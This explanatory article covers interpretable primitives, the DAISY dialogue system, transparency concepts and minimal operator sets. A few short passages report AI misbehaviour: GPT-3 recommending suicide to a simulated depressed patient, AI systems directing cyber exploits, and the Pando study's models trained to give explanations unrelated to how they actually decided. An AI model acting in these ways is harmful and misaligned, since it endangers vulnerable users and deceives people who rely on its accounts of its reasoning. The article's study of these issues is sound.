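# Interpretable primitives: how many an AI system needs to explain its reasoning, and how high-level they must be

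## What are interpretable primitives, and why do their number and level matter?

An interpretable primitive is an operation, such as "find all", "sort" or "compare", that a computer system carries out as a single step and whose purpose and workings a person can readily understand. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers propose building systems that make decisions by combining such operations, so that people can read and correct the reasoning. How well this works depends on how many primitives a system has and how much each of them does.

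Suppose that someone asks a dialogue system "Which is the largest city in France?", and that the system has a database of countries, cities and rivers. Wahde and Virgolin (2023), in *DAISY*, an account of a working system of this kind, answer the question in five steps:

1. FindAll: retrieve every item in the category "city".
2. FindAll: keep the items that belong to France.
3. SortDescending: order them by population, largest first.
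4. GetElement: take the first item on the list.
5. GetValue: read off its name.

Each named operation here is a *primitive*, a step that the system does not break down further when it explains itself. The five steps, with their order and their arguments (the details a step needs, such as "city" or "population"), form a *program*. Programs can also branch. Wahde and Virgolin describe a restaurant assistant that counts the vegetarian dishes on the menu, then gives one reply if the count is zero and another if it is higher. A *trace* records what a program did on one occasion, so a trace of the restaurant program contains only one of its two replies. The *library* is the set of all the primitives that a system's programs draw on. It can contain fewer primitives than a single program has steps. The answer about France takes five steps but only four primitives, because it uses FindAll twice.

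A primitive's *level* is how much work it does. A logic gate, which combines two bits into one, is low-level, and an operation that finds all the cities in France in one step is much higher-level. A library's *expressiveness* is the range of tasks its primitives can carry out in combination. The four primitives above can also find the longest river in Italy, if the database lists rivers and their lengths, but they cannot add two populations.

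These terms are now used beyond dialogue systems, though researchers define them slightly differently. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use a library of primitives to build AI agents that operate software tools, and their system records a trace of every run. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines a primitive as "a leaf that computes". It works on data and never takes a combination of other steps as its argument; a separate class of operators does that. Wahde and Virgolin include conditional branching among their elementary actions, whereas in Forethought branching belongs to the language that joins the primitives together. Two libraries with the same number of primitives may therefore differ in what they can do.

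### The 2021 proposal

Mattias Wahde and Marco Virgolin, both then at Chalmers University of Technology, had made the general proposal two years earlier in *The five Is* (2021). They present interpretable primitives as the first of five design principles for conversational AI, meaning systems that talk with people in text or speech. They define these primitives as "components that perform high-level operations" whose purpose and workings people can easily understand, such as sorting operations, fetch commands and comparison conditions.

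Wahde and Virgolin argued against black boxes, components whose inner workings people cannot follow. Their main example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which answered many queries sensibly but occasionally failed badly. In one test, it recommended suicide to a researcher posing as a patient with depression. Wahde and Virgolin would still let black boxes help recognise what a user wants or vary the wording of a reply, but would exclude them from the part of the system that makes decisions.

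Wahde and Virgolin write that a set of primitives, such as sorts and comparisons, "need not be sufficiently expressive to carry out all forms of computation". It only has to let the system do its own task; a restaurant assistant, for example, does not have to forecast the weather. But the primitives must also be so high-level that a combination of "rather a large number" of them would still be interpretable. Wahde and Virgolin leave the number and nature of the primitives to further work, and say the answer will most likely depend on the application.

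The second condition matters most, but the 2021 paper gives no test for it. The only program it prints has four steps, which a person can certainly follow, but the proposal depends on whether a person can also follow forty or four thousand.

### Developers and lay users

Whether a step is easy to understand depends on the reader. Wahde and Virgolin propose separate principles for two kinds of reader. The first, interpretability, is for developers, who need an overview of the system to track what it does and correct it. The second, the inherent capability to explain, is for anyone who uses the system and wants to know, in non-technical language, why it gave a certain answer. Their example is a truck or forklift driver whose decision-support system suggests a manoeuvre that looks wrong.

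The 2021 paper illustrates both uses, apparently by accident. Its four-step program is supposed to find the second largest city in France, but it sorts the cities in ascending order of population and takes the second element, which gives the second smallest. The program's plain-language explanation repeats the mistake. A developer can fix the program by changing one word, and a user who reads the explanation carefully can tell not to trust the answer. Mistakes in the weights of a neural network are seldom so easy to find. Still, readable steps help only if people read them, and this mistake remained in the published paper.

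Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, point out that a doctor also explains a diagnosis differently to patients and to colleagues. She tells a patient the main indications in the test results. With colleagues, she can go through the technical steps from symptoms and tests to the diagnosis, so that they can check it. Doran and colleagues add that a simplified, incomplete account may be better for the patient. In a system of primitives, "take element 1 of list 2" may suit a developer but baffle a diner. The diner may be satisfied with "I looked for the best match", but that may give the developer nothing to check.

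A user who asks about one answer needs the trace for that answer, but a developer needs the program with all its branches because she has to vouch for answers the system has not given yet.

### Readable parts, or explanations afterwards

In most work on understanding AI, researchers instead train the most capable model they can and try to explain it later. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the field the same way, into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation (explanation after the fact), which concerns what else people can learn from it. According to the paper's later version, the post hoc route is attractive because people can interpret an opaque model without sacrificing any of its predictive performance.

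A second reason is that the black boxes are already in use. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Someone has to find out why, and building the next system from interpretable components would not help with that.

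In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a model afterwards by building a second, simpler model to imitate it. If the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first, so the two must differ somewhere. If they match 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. An explanation can also be wrong when the outputs match. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions quite well from race. A defendant would then be told that the prediction rests on race, when the original model never used it. Such an explanation is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not describe what the system did.

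Rudin's argument applies most strongly to imitation models. Other researchers get better evidence of what a network computes by changing its internal components and measuring the effect on the output. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) finds that the resulting explanations are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into a high-level account of the model's behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods of this sort identify the computation behind a single token (a word or piece of a word), and it is hard to tell whether they have found the whole mechanism or one of several. The same paper describes these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

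This is again a problem of number and level. Someone who takes apart a finished network has to accept the many pieces that training produced, whatever their size, while someone who builds a system from primitives can choose their size. The builder can also make explanations faithful more easily, since the explanation in Wahde and Virgolin's system lists the exact steps the program took.

Gao and colleagues note that models built to be transparent have historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, although Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between the two routes, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts from a collection of more than 33,000. The concepts show which ideas contributed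 to an output, but they are not operations, so a list of them does not show what steps the model took or in what order.

### Three kinds of transparency

"Transparent" is too loose a word for judging a system of primitives, and Lipton splits it into three properties.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition restrict disagreement to several orders of magnitude. *Decomposability* concerns the model's parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning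 procedure that produced the model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, arrives at a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Some later surveys, including *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), instead use "algorithmic transparency" to mean a person's understanding of how the finished model produces its output.

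Interpretable primitives provide decomposability more or less by definition. Wahde and Virgolin explicitly give up algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense. They write that the methods that assemble a program may be opaque, provided that the resulting system is interpretable.

Simulatability depends on a model's size, so clear parts alone cannot guarantee it. Lipton observes that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though every rule in the list is plain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that a decomposable model is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole. In practice, researchers limit model size directly, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by capping the depth of its decision trees. Researchers can also measure simulatability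 and decomposability separately. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the number of steps it takes on a single case. A decision tree may have a huge number of nodes, but any one case passes through only a few of them, so a person might be able to follow the case without understanding the whole tree. Similarly, a program can be long while the trace of one run is short. Such a system may be clear enough for a user who asks about one answer, but not for a developer who has to understand all of them.

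Even decomposability explains less than it seems to, because the meaning of one part can depend on the others. Lipton warns that in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. The result of a program step also depends on the steps before it. "Take the first item" yields the largest city after a descending sort and the smallest after an ascending one, though the step is equally clear in both cases.

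### Longer programs or fuller steps

Smaller libraries need longer programs. Ignoring arguments, *k* primitives can form *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different sequences of *n* steps, so a library needs at least log *N* / log *k* steps per program to offer *N* different programs of equal length. For 100,000 programs, two primitives need seventeen steps, ten need five, and a hundred need three. Expanding the library from ten primitives to a hundred therefore saves only two steps. These figures are minimums, because most sequences do nothing useful.

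Lowering the level lengthens the trace much faster. Suppose the library has no SortDescending, so the program must order the cities by comparing two at a time. Repeatedly picking out the largest remaining city takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons for a hundred cities. With a loop, the program grows by only a few lines, but the trace grows from five entries to about five thousand. Hardly anyone will read that many, even though each entry is easy to understand.

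Raising the level shortens the program but can leave more unexplained. A single primitive, FindLargestCity, would reduce the program to one step, whose explanation ("I found the largest city in France") only repeats the question. The library would also have to grow, because questions about rivers would need another primitive. By contrast, Wahde and Virgolin point out that their generic sequence could, with other arguments, tell a bus passenger which stop is the second from here.

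The five-step program is between these extremes, and it also hides details. In the database sample that Wahde and Virgolin print, the entry for Paris has no population. Whether the system names the right city therefore depends on where SortDescending puts entries with missing values, which the reader can't learn from the five steps.

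## How does a system reason and explain itself with primitives?

The five-step answer about France comes from DAISY (Dialogue Architecture for Intelligent SYstems), which Wahde and Virgolin built to show that their principles can work in practice. DAISY is a dialogue manager, the part of a conversational system that identifies what the user wants, works out the answer and puts it into words. *A Dialogue manager for task-oriented agents based on dialogue building-blocks* (Wahde, 2019) introduced it with an agent that gave travel and tourist information. The 2019 version already reasoned in generic steps, and the 2023 version added the ability to explain its answers and learn new tasks in conversation.

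DAISY handles questions that have definite answers, such as whether there is a direct flight to London on Saturday morning. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, call such systems task-oriented agents, unlike chatbots, which only have to keep up a casual conversation. Older task-oriented agents were often fairly transparent too. GUS, a 1977 system, kept a form with slots such as departure city and date, which the user could fill in any order. But Wahde and Virgolin regard that transparency as a by-product, because black boxes were not a concern for the designers.

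### Separate memories for facts and procedures

DAISY's long-term memory consists of a declarative memory, which contains facts, and a procedural memory, which contains instructions for using them. A separate working memory starts empty and fills as the conversation goes on.

The facts take the form of data items. Each item has an identifier and a list of tags with values, such as "population: 880,000". A real agent would normally have thousands of items, but six are enough to follow one question. Suppose the database contains these, with rounded populations:

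| ID | Name | Category | Belongs to | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | France | country | Europe | 68,000,000 |
| D2 | Lyon | city | France | 520,000 |
| D3 | Rome | city, capital | Italy | 2,750,000 |
| D4 | Paris | city, capital | France | 2,100,000 |
| D5 | Loire | river | France | none |
| D6 | Marseille | city | France | 880,000 |

DAISY's procedural memory contains input items, cognitive items and output items. An input item lists the sentence patterns that DAISY can recognise and points to the cognitive item that handles them. A cognitive item contains a program, whose primitives Wahde and Virgolin call cognitive actions. An output item lists patterns for the reply.

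Because the facts are separate, a restaurant can reuse another restaurant's agent and replace only details such as the menu and opening hours. Wahde and Virgolin suggest that a museum guide could even become a city guide in this way. But some neural dialogue systems learn to build their sentences around particular facts, so changing the database can make them produce faulty replies.

### One question from start to finish

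A user types "Which is the largest city in France?" The sentence matches a pattern in an input item, which sends DAISY to the cognitive item with the five-step program. Each step adds something to working memory and contributes a sentence to the explanation:

| Step and arguments | Added to working memory | Sentence for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FindAll (category, city) | Lyon, Rome, Paris, Marseille | I retrieved all items in the city category |
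| FindAll (belongs to, France) | Lyon, Paris, Marseille | I kept the items that belong to France |
| SortDescending (population) | Paris, Marseille, Lyon | I sorted them by population, largest first |
| GetElement (1) | Paris | I took the first item |
| GetValue (name) | name = "Paris" | I read off its name |

The first sentence uses Wahde and Virgolin's wording, and the rest follow its pattern. The lists in working memory contain pointers to data items, so GetElement returns the whole entry for Paris, with its category, country and population. GetValue then extracts the name as text, and the output item inserts it into a reply. If an output item has several patterns, DAISY picks one at random, which changes the wording but not the answer.

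Without the second FindAll, DAISY would answer "Rome". Swapping the two FindAll steps would not change the answer, because the Loire would still be filtered out, just one step later. If GetElement came before SortDescending, DAISY would answer "Lyon", the first French city in the database.

### Branches

Every primitive in a DAISY program also specifies which one comes next. In the France program, each points to the one below it, but a primitive can have several possible successors. The restaurant assistant's program is an example. Suppose that the menu consists of an omelette, a lentil curry and a steak, and a guest asks "Do you have any vegetarian dishes?" The program could run like this:

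1. FindAll: retrieve the dishes (omelette, lentil curry, steak).
2. FindAll: keep the vegetarian ones (omelette, lentil curry).
3. Count: count the items on the list (2).
4. Branch: if the count is 0, go to the output item for "I'm sorry, we don't have any"; if it is higher, go to the one for "Yes we do".

The guest gets the second reply. The example also shows a limit to separating facts from procedures: Wahde and Virgolin concede that the two remain connected through the format of the data items. If the next restaurant labels its vegetarian dishes "meat-free" and the program looks for "vegetarian", the count will be zero, and the agent will wrongly turn vegetarians away.

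### Explanations from the run itself

Each primitive includes a sentence template with gaps for its arguments. When FindAll runs with the arguments "category" and "city", DAISY fills the gaps to produce the sentence "I retrieved all items in the city category". It joins the sentences from all the steps with words such as "next" and "finally", and keeps the result in working memory in case the user asks for it. The explanation is therefore a record of the steps DAISY ran, and DAISY doesn't need a second model to produce it.

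*Models with Verbally Enunciated Explanations* (Wahde, 2024) extends this idea beyond dialogue. It defines a MOVEE as a model made of separate components, each of which can describe its own work in words. A description has a fixed part, such as "I sorted the list of", and a part that depends on the situation, such as what the list contains. Each component has to be high-level enough for its description to make sense to a person. The definition suits systems that work mostly in sequence, and Wahde accepts that building a MOVEE may be difficult or even impossible in many cases.

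His working example is a later version of DAISY. A user asks for the second largest city in France, is told "Marseille", and asks how DAISY got the answer. DAISY replies that it found all the countries, picked out France, got the list of cities, sorted it by population from largest to smallest, took the second element and read off the name. This program apparently uses a list of cities in the entry for France, whereas the five-step program checks the country in each city's entry. If France's list omitted Marseille, only the later program would go wrong, but a developer could at least tell from the explanation which list to check.

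Wahde also imagines explanations that give reasons. In one, a passenger asks why a vehicle has just accelerated, and the vehicle replies that it is gaining speed before a climb 2 km ahead, which will save fuel. A template attached to an "accelerate" primitive could not supply that reason. Some component would have to compare fuel use at different speeds, and the explanation would have to use the result. Another example is a system Wahde was developing at the time to help ships' captains avoid collisions. It would tell the captain when another ship will come too close and which of the international collision rules will then apply. This reason is easier to obtain because a component that applies a rule can name it.

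Loops are harder to explain than straight sequences. If a program repeats an action ten times, listing every repetition would be tedious, so Wahde proposes a summary such as "I iterated action A ten times". To produce such summaries, someone has to write not only a template for each primitive but also the part of the system that determines what to leave out.

### What "correct by construction" guarantees

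Wahde calls these explanations *correct by construction*, because each sentence states exactly what its component does. A language model's account of its own work has no such guarantee. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about data such as flight records. In one example, a user asks how it computed each airline's on-time rate. The system replies that it removed cancelled flights, counted arrivals up to 15 minutes late as on time, grouped the flights by airline and divided one total by the other. DAISY could have produced much the same text, but this system's language model writes the reply from the dataset's description and the recent conversation, without running any code, so the reply's accuracy depends on the model.

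Researchers can even train a model to give the wrong explanation. *Pando* (2026) trained some models to make decisions by one rule and explain those decisions by another, which used entirely different information.

A sequence of steps explains a result only if each step means something to people. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) formalizes this condition. For a decision list, which is a series of if-then rules, an explanation can follow the model's own structure to the output. Tracing an input through the attention heads of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, counts as an explanation under this definition only if the heads have interpretations of their own.

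The guarantee covers which operations ran, in what order and with what arguments, but not whether the answer is correct. If someone mistakenly adds a zero to Lyon's population, making it 5,200,000, DAISY will name Lyon as the largest city in France and give the same five-sentence explanation as before, and every sentence will be true. The explanation includes the fact that DAISY sorted by population, but not the populations themselves. A template that listed them would expose the mistake, but with a hundred cities the explanation would be very long.

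The guarantee also depends on the people who write the templates. If a programmer changes SortDescending so that it drops cities with no recorded population, and forgets to change the template, the explanation will no longer be complete. A small library makes this easier to prevent, because someone has to check only one template per primitive, and the check then holds for every program that uses that primitive.

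DAISY's explanation starts only after the system has matched the user's sentence to a pattern, so it does not justify the match. Wahde and Virgolin argue that the explanation still helps when DAISY misinterprets a request, because the user can see which question the system answered.

The explanation also doesn't tell the user why the program has these steps. Whoever taught DAISY the program chose to have "largest" mean population rather than area. DAISY can report that it sorted the cities by population, but not the reason for that choice. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) makes the same point about transparent models in general, that people can inspect such a model without learning why it looks as it does.

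### Teaching a new procedure

The teacher does not have to be a programmer. Developers can assemble DAISY's programs in an editor, but Wahde and Virgolin also wanted someone like a restaurant owner to be able to set up an agent. The phrase "Let me teach you something" switches DAISY into a learning mode. Each primitive has one or more phrases that identify it, and DAISY builds the program as the teacher describes the steps:

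1. The teacher says to consider all cities in France, and DAISY adds two FindAll steps, one for the cities and one for France.
2. The teacher says to sort in falling order on population, and DAISY adds a sorting step.
3. The teacher describes the remaining steps in the same way.
4. The teacher says "Then present the value found", and DAISY creates the cognitive item and an output item for the reply.
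5. The teacher gives the question that the program should answer, and DAISY creates an input item with that question as its pattern.

One sentence from the teacher can add two primitives, as in the first step. People can therefore teach at a higher level than the system uses to run and explain its programs.

The method is still demanding for the teacher, who has to know the steps and use DAISY's key phrases. DAISY gives some guidance, such as pointing out instructions it cannot interpret, and Wahde and Virgolin call their implementation relatively simple. Large language models accept much freer wording, but this kind of teaching is still necessary. According to *CoDial*, a later project on dialogue systems, domain experts still need to define how a dialogue should go, and the technical difficulty of doing so remains an obstacle.

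After the lesson, DAISY can answer only one question, about France. Teaching it the same program again for every country would be tedious, so it looks for a way to generalise:

1. It checks the data items used in the second FindAll step and finds that France belongs to the category "country".
2. It searches the database for other countries and finds, say, Italy and Spain.
3. It asks the teacher whether the procedure should work for any country.
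4. If the teacher agrees, it replaces "France" with a variable in the input pattern and in the second FindAll step.

DAISY can then name the largest city in Italy. If someone asks for the largest city in Paris, it replies that it cannot answer because Paris is not a country. The generalisation changes an argument but not the steps, so the teacher would have to give another lesson before DAISY could find the *smallest* city in Italy.

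DAISY learns only what the teacher accepts. The 2021 paper applies the same rule to facts. In its example, an agent that knows Mars has two moons asks whether Venus has any instead of storing a guess. Wahde and Virgolin conclude that the agent cannot learn unwanted skills.

The agent can, however, learn the teacher's mistakes. The teaching dialogue in the 2021 paper, like the program printed there, sorts in ascending order when the question asks for the *n*th largest city. The agent replies "Understood". It cannot detect that the steps do not fit the question, because it treats the question only as a pattern to match.

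### How well DAISY answered

Wahde and Virgolin tested DAISY on two public collections of dialogues. Key-Value Retrieval (KVR) contains requests to an in-car assistant, and Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz (MWOZ) contains requests for tourist information. They used the navigation, scheduling and weather categories from KVR, and the hotels, restaurants and attractions categories from MWOZ.

They trained one agent for each collection, with a single example per category, using a library of 15 primitives. For navigation, the example was "Where is the nearest coffee or tea place?" They created 15 test questions per category by combining three wordings of the request, including the one they had taught the agent, with five sets of details, such as different destinations.

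On its own, DAISY recognises only the patterns it has learned. Wahde and Virgolin therefore added the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that converts sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare for similarity. They used it to match each request to the most similar one DAISY had learned.

DAISY was compared with two neural systems from 2020, DF-Net and GPT-3. DF-Net had learned from the full training data of each collection. GPT-3 received only two worked examples with each question and a database of at most three items, because its prompt length was limited. Both systems are now outdated, so the scores do not show how DAISY would compare with current language models.

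The scores depend on whether a reply contains the right details, such as names, times and prices. *Precision* is the share of the details in the replies that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the expected details that the replies contain. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On the specially prepared questions, the results in per cent were:

| System | KVR precision | KVR recall | KVR F1 | MWOZ precision | MWOZ recall | MWOZ F1 |
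|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAISY with encoder | 100.0 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| DF-Net | 51.6 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 38.6 |

DAISY had the best F1 on KVR, and GPT-3 had the best on MWOZ. Wahde and Virgolin explain in a note that the set-up guaranteed DAISY's perfect precision, because the system could not retrieve a wrong detail on these tests. Its recall is more informative. It was 66.7% in three of the six categories, as it would be if the encoder failed to match one of the three wordings. The test therefore measured the encoder more than the primitives, which produce the right answer whenever they receive the right request.

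The original KVR dialogues were much harder, because they contain many types of request and DAISY had learned only one per category. Its precision was 92.3% and its recall 32.1%, compared with 68.3% and 57.6% for DF-Net. The comparison is rough, since Wahde and Virgolin tested DAISY only on the first turn of each dialogue. The details DAISY gave were usually right, but it left out about two thirds of those expected. For instance, it had learned to reply with the time of an appointment, while one reply in the data also includes the date and mentions that the user's sister will be there. More lessons would have helped, but Wahde and Virgolin worried that they might seem to give DAISY an unfair advantage.

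The results for the original MWOZ dialogues are unreliable. The paper reports a precision of 86.5% for DAISY, and 20.5% for both recall and F1. These cannot all be correct, because that precision and recall would give an F1 of about 33%. DAISY nearly equalled DF-Net's F1 of 34.8% if the recall is right, but was far behind if the F1 is right.

The systems also failed in different ways. DF-Net answered a question about Friday's weather in Chicago with "It will be DownTown Chicago on Friday in Monday". GPT-3, asked for the address of a place called Ballare, gave the name and address of Broughton House. Wahde and Virgolin found that GPT-3 sometimes repeated an answer from one of its worked examples. When DAISY accepted only exact matches for the details in a request, it replied that it did not understand an unfamiliar question about Indian restaurants. Wahde and Virgolin think that users of task-oriented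 agents may prefer such a system, though they had not yet studied how users respond to DAISY or its explanations.

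## Why not use the smallest set that can express everything?

A very small library can be highly expressive. In some fields a single primitive is enough, but programs written with it are so long that few people could follow them.

### One gate for all of logic

The best-known example is NAND ("not and"), a logic gate that outputs 0 if both its input bits are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can compute every Boolean function (one whose inputs and outputs are bits). Charles Peirce discovered this around 1880 but didn't publish it, and others published it in the 1910s (Odrzywołek, 2026, *Diversity of EML-type operators*).

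XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, takes four NANDs:

1. M = NAND(A, B)
2. P = NAND(A, M)
3. Q = NAND(B, M)
4. Output = NAND(P, Q)

| A | B | M | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone can check the table, but the four steps are a poor explanation of XOR compared with the words "exactly one".

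Addition takes many more gates. A circuit can add two binary numbers as people do on paper, column by column from the right. In each column it combines one bit from each number with the carry from the previous column. The XOR of these three bits is that column's digit of the sum, and computing it takes two XORs, or eight NANDs. A ninth NAND computes the next carry from the M values of the two XORs. A 32-bit adder built this way needs 9 × 32 = 288 gates.

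Suppose a user asks DAISY for the combined population of Paris and Marseille. With a primitive called Add, the explanation is one line: "I added 2,100,000 and 880,000." With NAND, it is 288 lines, starting with "I took the NAND of 0 and 0 and got 1". Each line is true and easy to understand, but the user would not learn from the explanation that DAISY had added two numbers.

### One operator for a scientific calculator

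Until 2026, nobody knew of a similar primitive for ordinary numbers. Then Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that one operator can do the work of a whole scientific calculator:

eml(*x*, *y*) = exp(*x*) − ln(*y*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, with *e* ≈ 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. The only other member of the set is the number 1. Odrzywołek listed 36 constants, variables, functions and operations that the operator would have to reproduce, then found it by exhaustive computer search.

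The exponential is easy. Since ln(1) = 0, eml(*x*, 1) is just exp(*x*). The logarithm takes three applications:

ln(*x*) = eml(1, eml(eml(1, *x*), 1))

*Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization*, a 2026 paper, proves this from the inside out:

1. eml(1, *x*) = *e* − ln(*x*). For *x* = 2, this is 2.025.
2. Applying eml to that result and 1 gives exp(*e* − ln(*x*)), which equals *e*<sup>*e*</sup>/*x*, or 7.577.
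3. Applying eml to 1 and that result gives *e* − ln(*e*<sup>*e*</sup>/*x*) = *e* − (*e* − ln(*x*)) = ln(*x*), or 0.693.

Everyday arithmetic needs longer formulas. The shortest formula for *x* + *y* has 19 symbols, nine of them eml. Odrzywołek's compiler, which translates ordinary formulas into this form without searching for the shortest version, produces 193 symbols for π and 287 for the average of two numbers. A slightly larger library can be much more convenient. Odrzywołek found that exp, ln and subtraction can also express everything on the calculator, and with them *x* − *y* takes one operation instead of five.

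"Elementary functions" here means those on the calculator. Some mathematicians also count the solutions of all polynomial equations, which eml cannot express in general. To compute functions such as sine, eml needs complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, so a user who asked for the sine of an ordinary angle would find them in the explanation.

The main advantage of eml is that every formula has the same structure, a tree of identical operations, so a computer can search for a formula that fits the data by adjusting numbers in a single large tree. In over 1,000 runs, Odrzywołek recovered the right formula every time when the tree had two levels, but in about 25% of runs at three or four levels and in fewer than 1% at five. All 448 attempts at six levels failed. He calls the recovered formulas legible, in contrast to the inner workings of ordinary neural networks, but they are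 legible mostly after someone translates them back into functions that people know.

Familiar primitives don't solve the problem if the library has too few. One of Odrzywołek's exercises is to turn *x* into −*x* using only three operations: add one, subtract one and take the reciprocal (1 divided by the number). One solution is to take the reciprocal, add one, take the reciprocal, subtract one, take the reciprocal and add one. Starting from 2, this gives 1/2, 3/2, 2/3, −1/3, −3 and finally −2. People learn all three operations at school, but hardly anyone would guess what the six steps do.

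### Counting the bits

The smallest library is often uneconomical even for a machine that never has to explain itself. *Description length* measures this. It is the number of bits needed to write down a library together with all the programs that use it:

total = bits for the library + bits for each program, given the library

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) states the resulting rule that a new primitive should enter the library only if it reduces the total. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that uses this rule to build its own library.

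When NAND is the only primitive, a circuit's description needs no bits to identify each primitive, but it must still specify where each gate gets its inputs. The 32-bit adder has 288 gates with two inputs each, or 576 connections. Adding the nine-gate circuit for one column to the library would reduce the total to 114, with 18 connections to define that circuit and three for each of its 32 uses.

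A new primitive does not always save more bits than it adds. For example, a library might have 15 primitives, as many as DAISY had in its tests, and be used to write 100 programs of five steps each. Choosing one of *k* primitives takes log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so each of the 500 steps takes 3.91 bits. The example leaves out the bits needed for the arguments and for defining the original 15 primitives, because neither changes.

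Suppose 20 of the programs sort a list in descending order and take the first item. A new primitive, GetLargest, could do both steps. It would save 20 steps, but defining it would take two, and choosing among 16 primitives would take 4 bits per step instead of 3.91. Alternatively, a developer could add LargestFrenchCity, which would replace all five steps of a single program.

| Library | Steps to write down | Bits per step | Total bits |
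|---|---|---|---|
| 15 primitives | 500 | 3.91 | 1,953 |
| 15 + GetLargest | 480 + 2 = 482 | 4.00 | 1,928 |
| 15 + LargestFrenchCity | 496 + 5 = 501 | 4.00 | 2,004 |

GetLargest saves 25 bits, and LargestFrenchCity adds 51. A two-step primitive is worth adding only if it appears in at least 14 of these programs.

### What the bits leave out

Description length doesn't depend on what a reader already knows. If 20 programs also contained FindAll followed by SortDescending, a primitive that combined the two would save the same 25 bits as GetLargest. But "the largest" is an everyday idea, while people have no word for "keep the matching items and put them in order". A primitive called Median also takes the same number of bits whether the reader is a statistician or a diner who has never heard the word.

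The measure also counts each program once, no matter how often people read its explanation. LargestFrenchCity adds 51 bits even if half the users ask for the largest city in France.

Software researchers have met a similar problem. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) warns that merely making programs shorter has "obvious failure modes", because code should also be natural, elegant and easy to extend. It therefore measures description length with a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each piece of code, and more probable code takes fewer bits to describe. If the probabilities come from code that people have written, familiar names and patterns take fewer bits, so the measure better reflects what programmers know, though not what people who don't program know.

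Compression explains only part of how people form abstractions. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which a DreamCoder-style model partly accounted for how people reuse abstractions. To match their behaviour, the model also needed other factors, such as a preference for efficient movements. The 2026 paper studies people who have to form abstractions before they know what tasks will come next. Developers who choose primitives don't know the future tasks either, so they can't measure how much their choices will shorten the programs for those tasks.

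### What a universal language gives up

A *universal* language can express every possible computation. Each NAND circuit has a fixed number of gates and handles inputs of a fixed size, so NAND circuits are not universal in this sense. A universal language also needs a way to repeat steps as often as necessary, but it still doesn't need many primitives. SUBLEQ, one of the earlier examples that Odrzywołek lists, is a computer design with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different step if the result is zero or less.

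Universality makes programs harder to check. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide a yes-or-no question about what programs in a universal language compute, unless the answer is the same for every program.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a developer had a tool that could tell, for any program, whether it always names the largest city in a country correctly. She could use it to find out whether some other program, X, ever finishes:

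1. She writes a new program that first runs X and then names the largest city correctly.
2. If X finishes, the new program always gives the right answer. If X runs for ever, the new program never answers.
3. She applies the tool to the new program, and the result tells her whether X finishes.

Alan Turing had already proved that no method can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

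Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes, so a tool can still check how the program is written, for instance whether it contains a FindAll step. The developer can also prove that one particular program is correct, but she can't count on a tool that can check correctness for every program.

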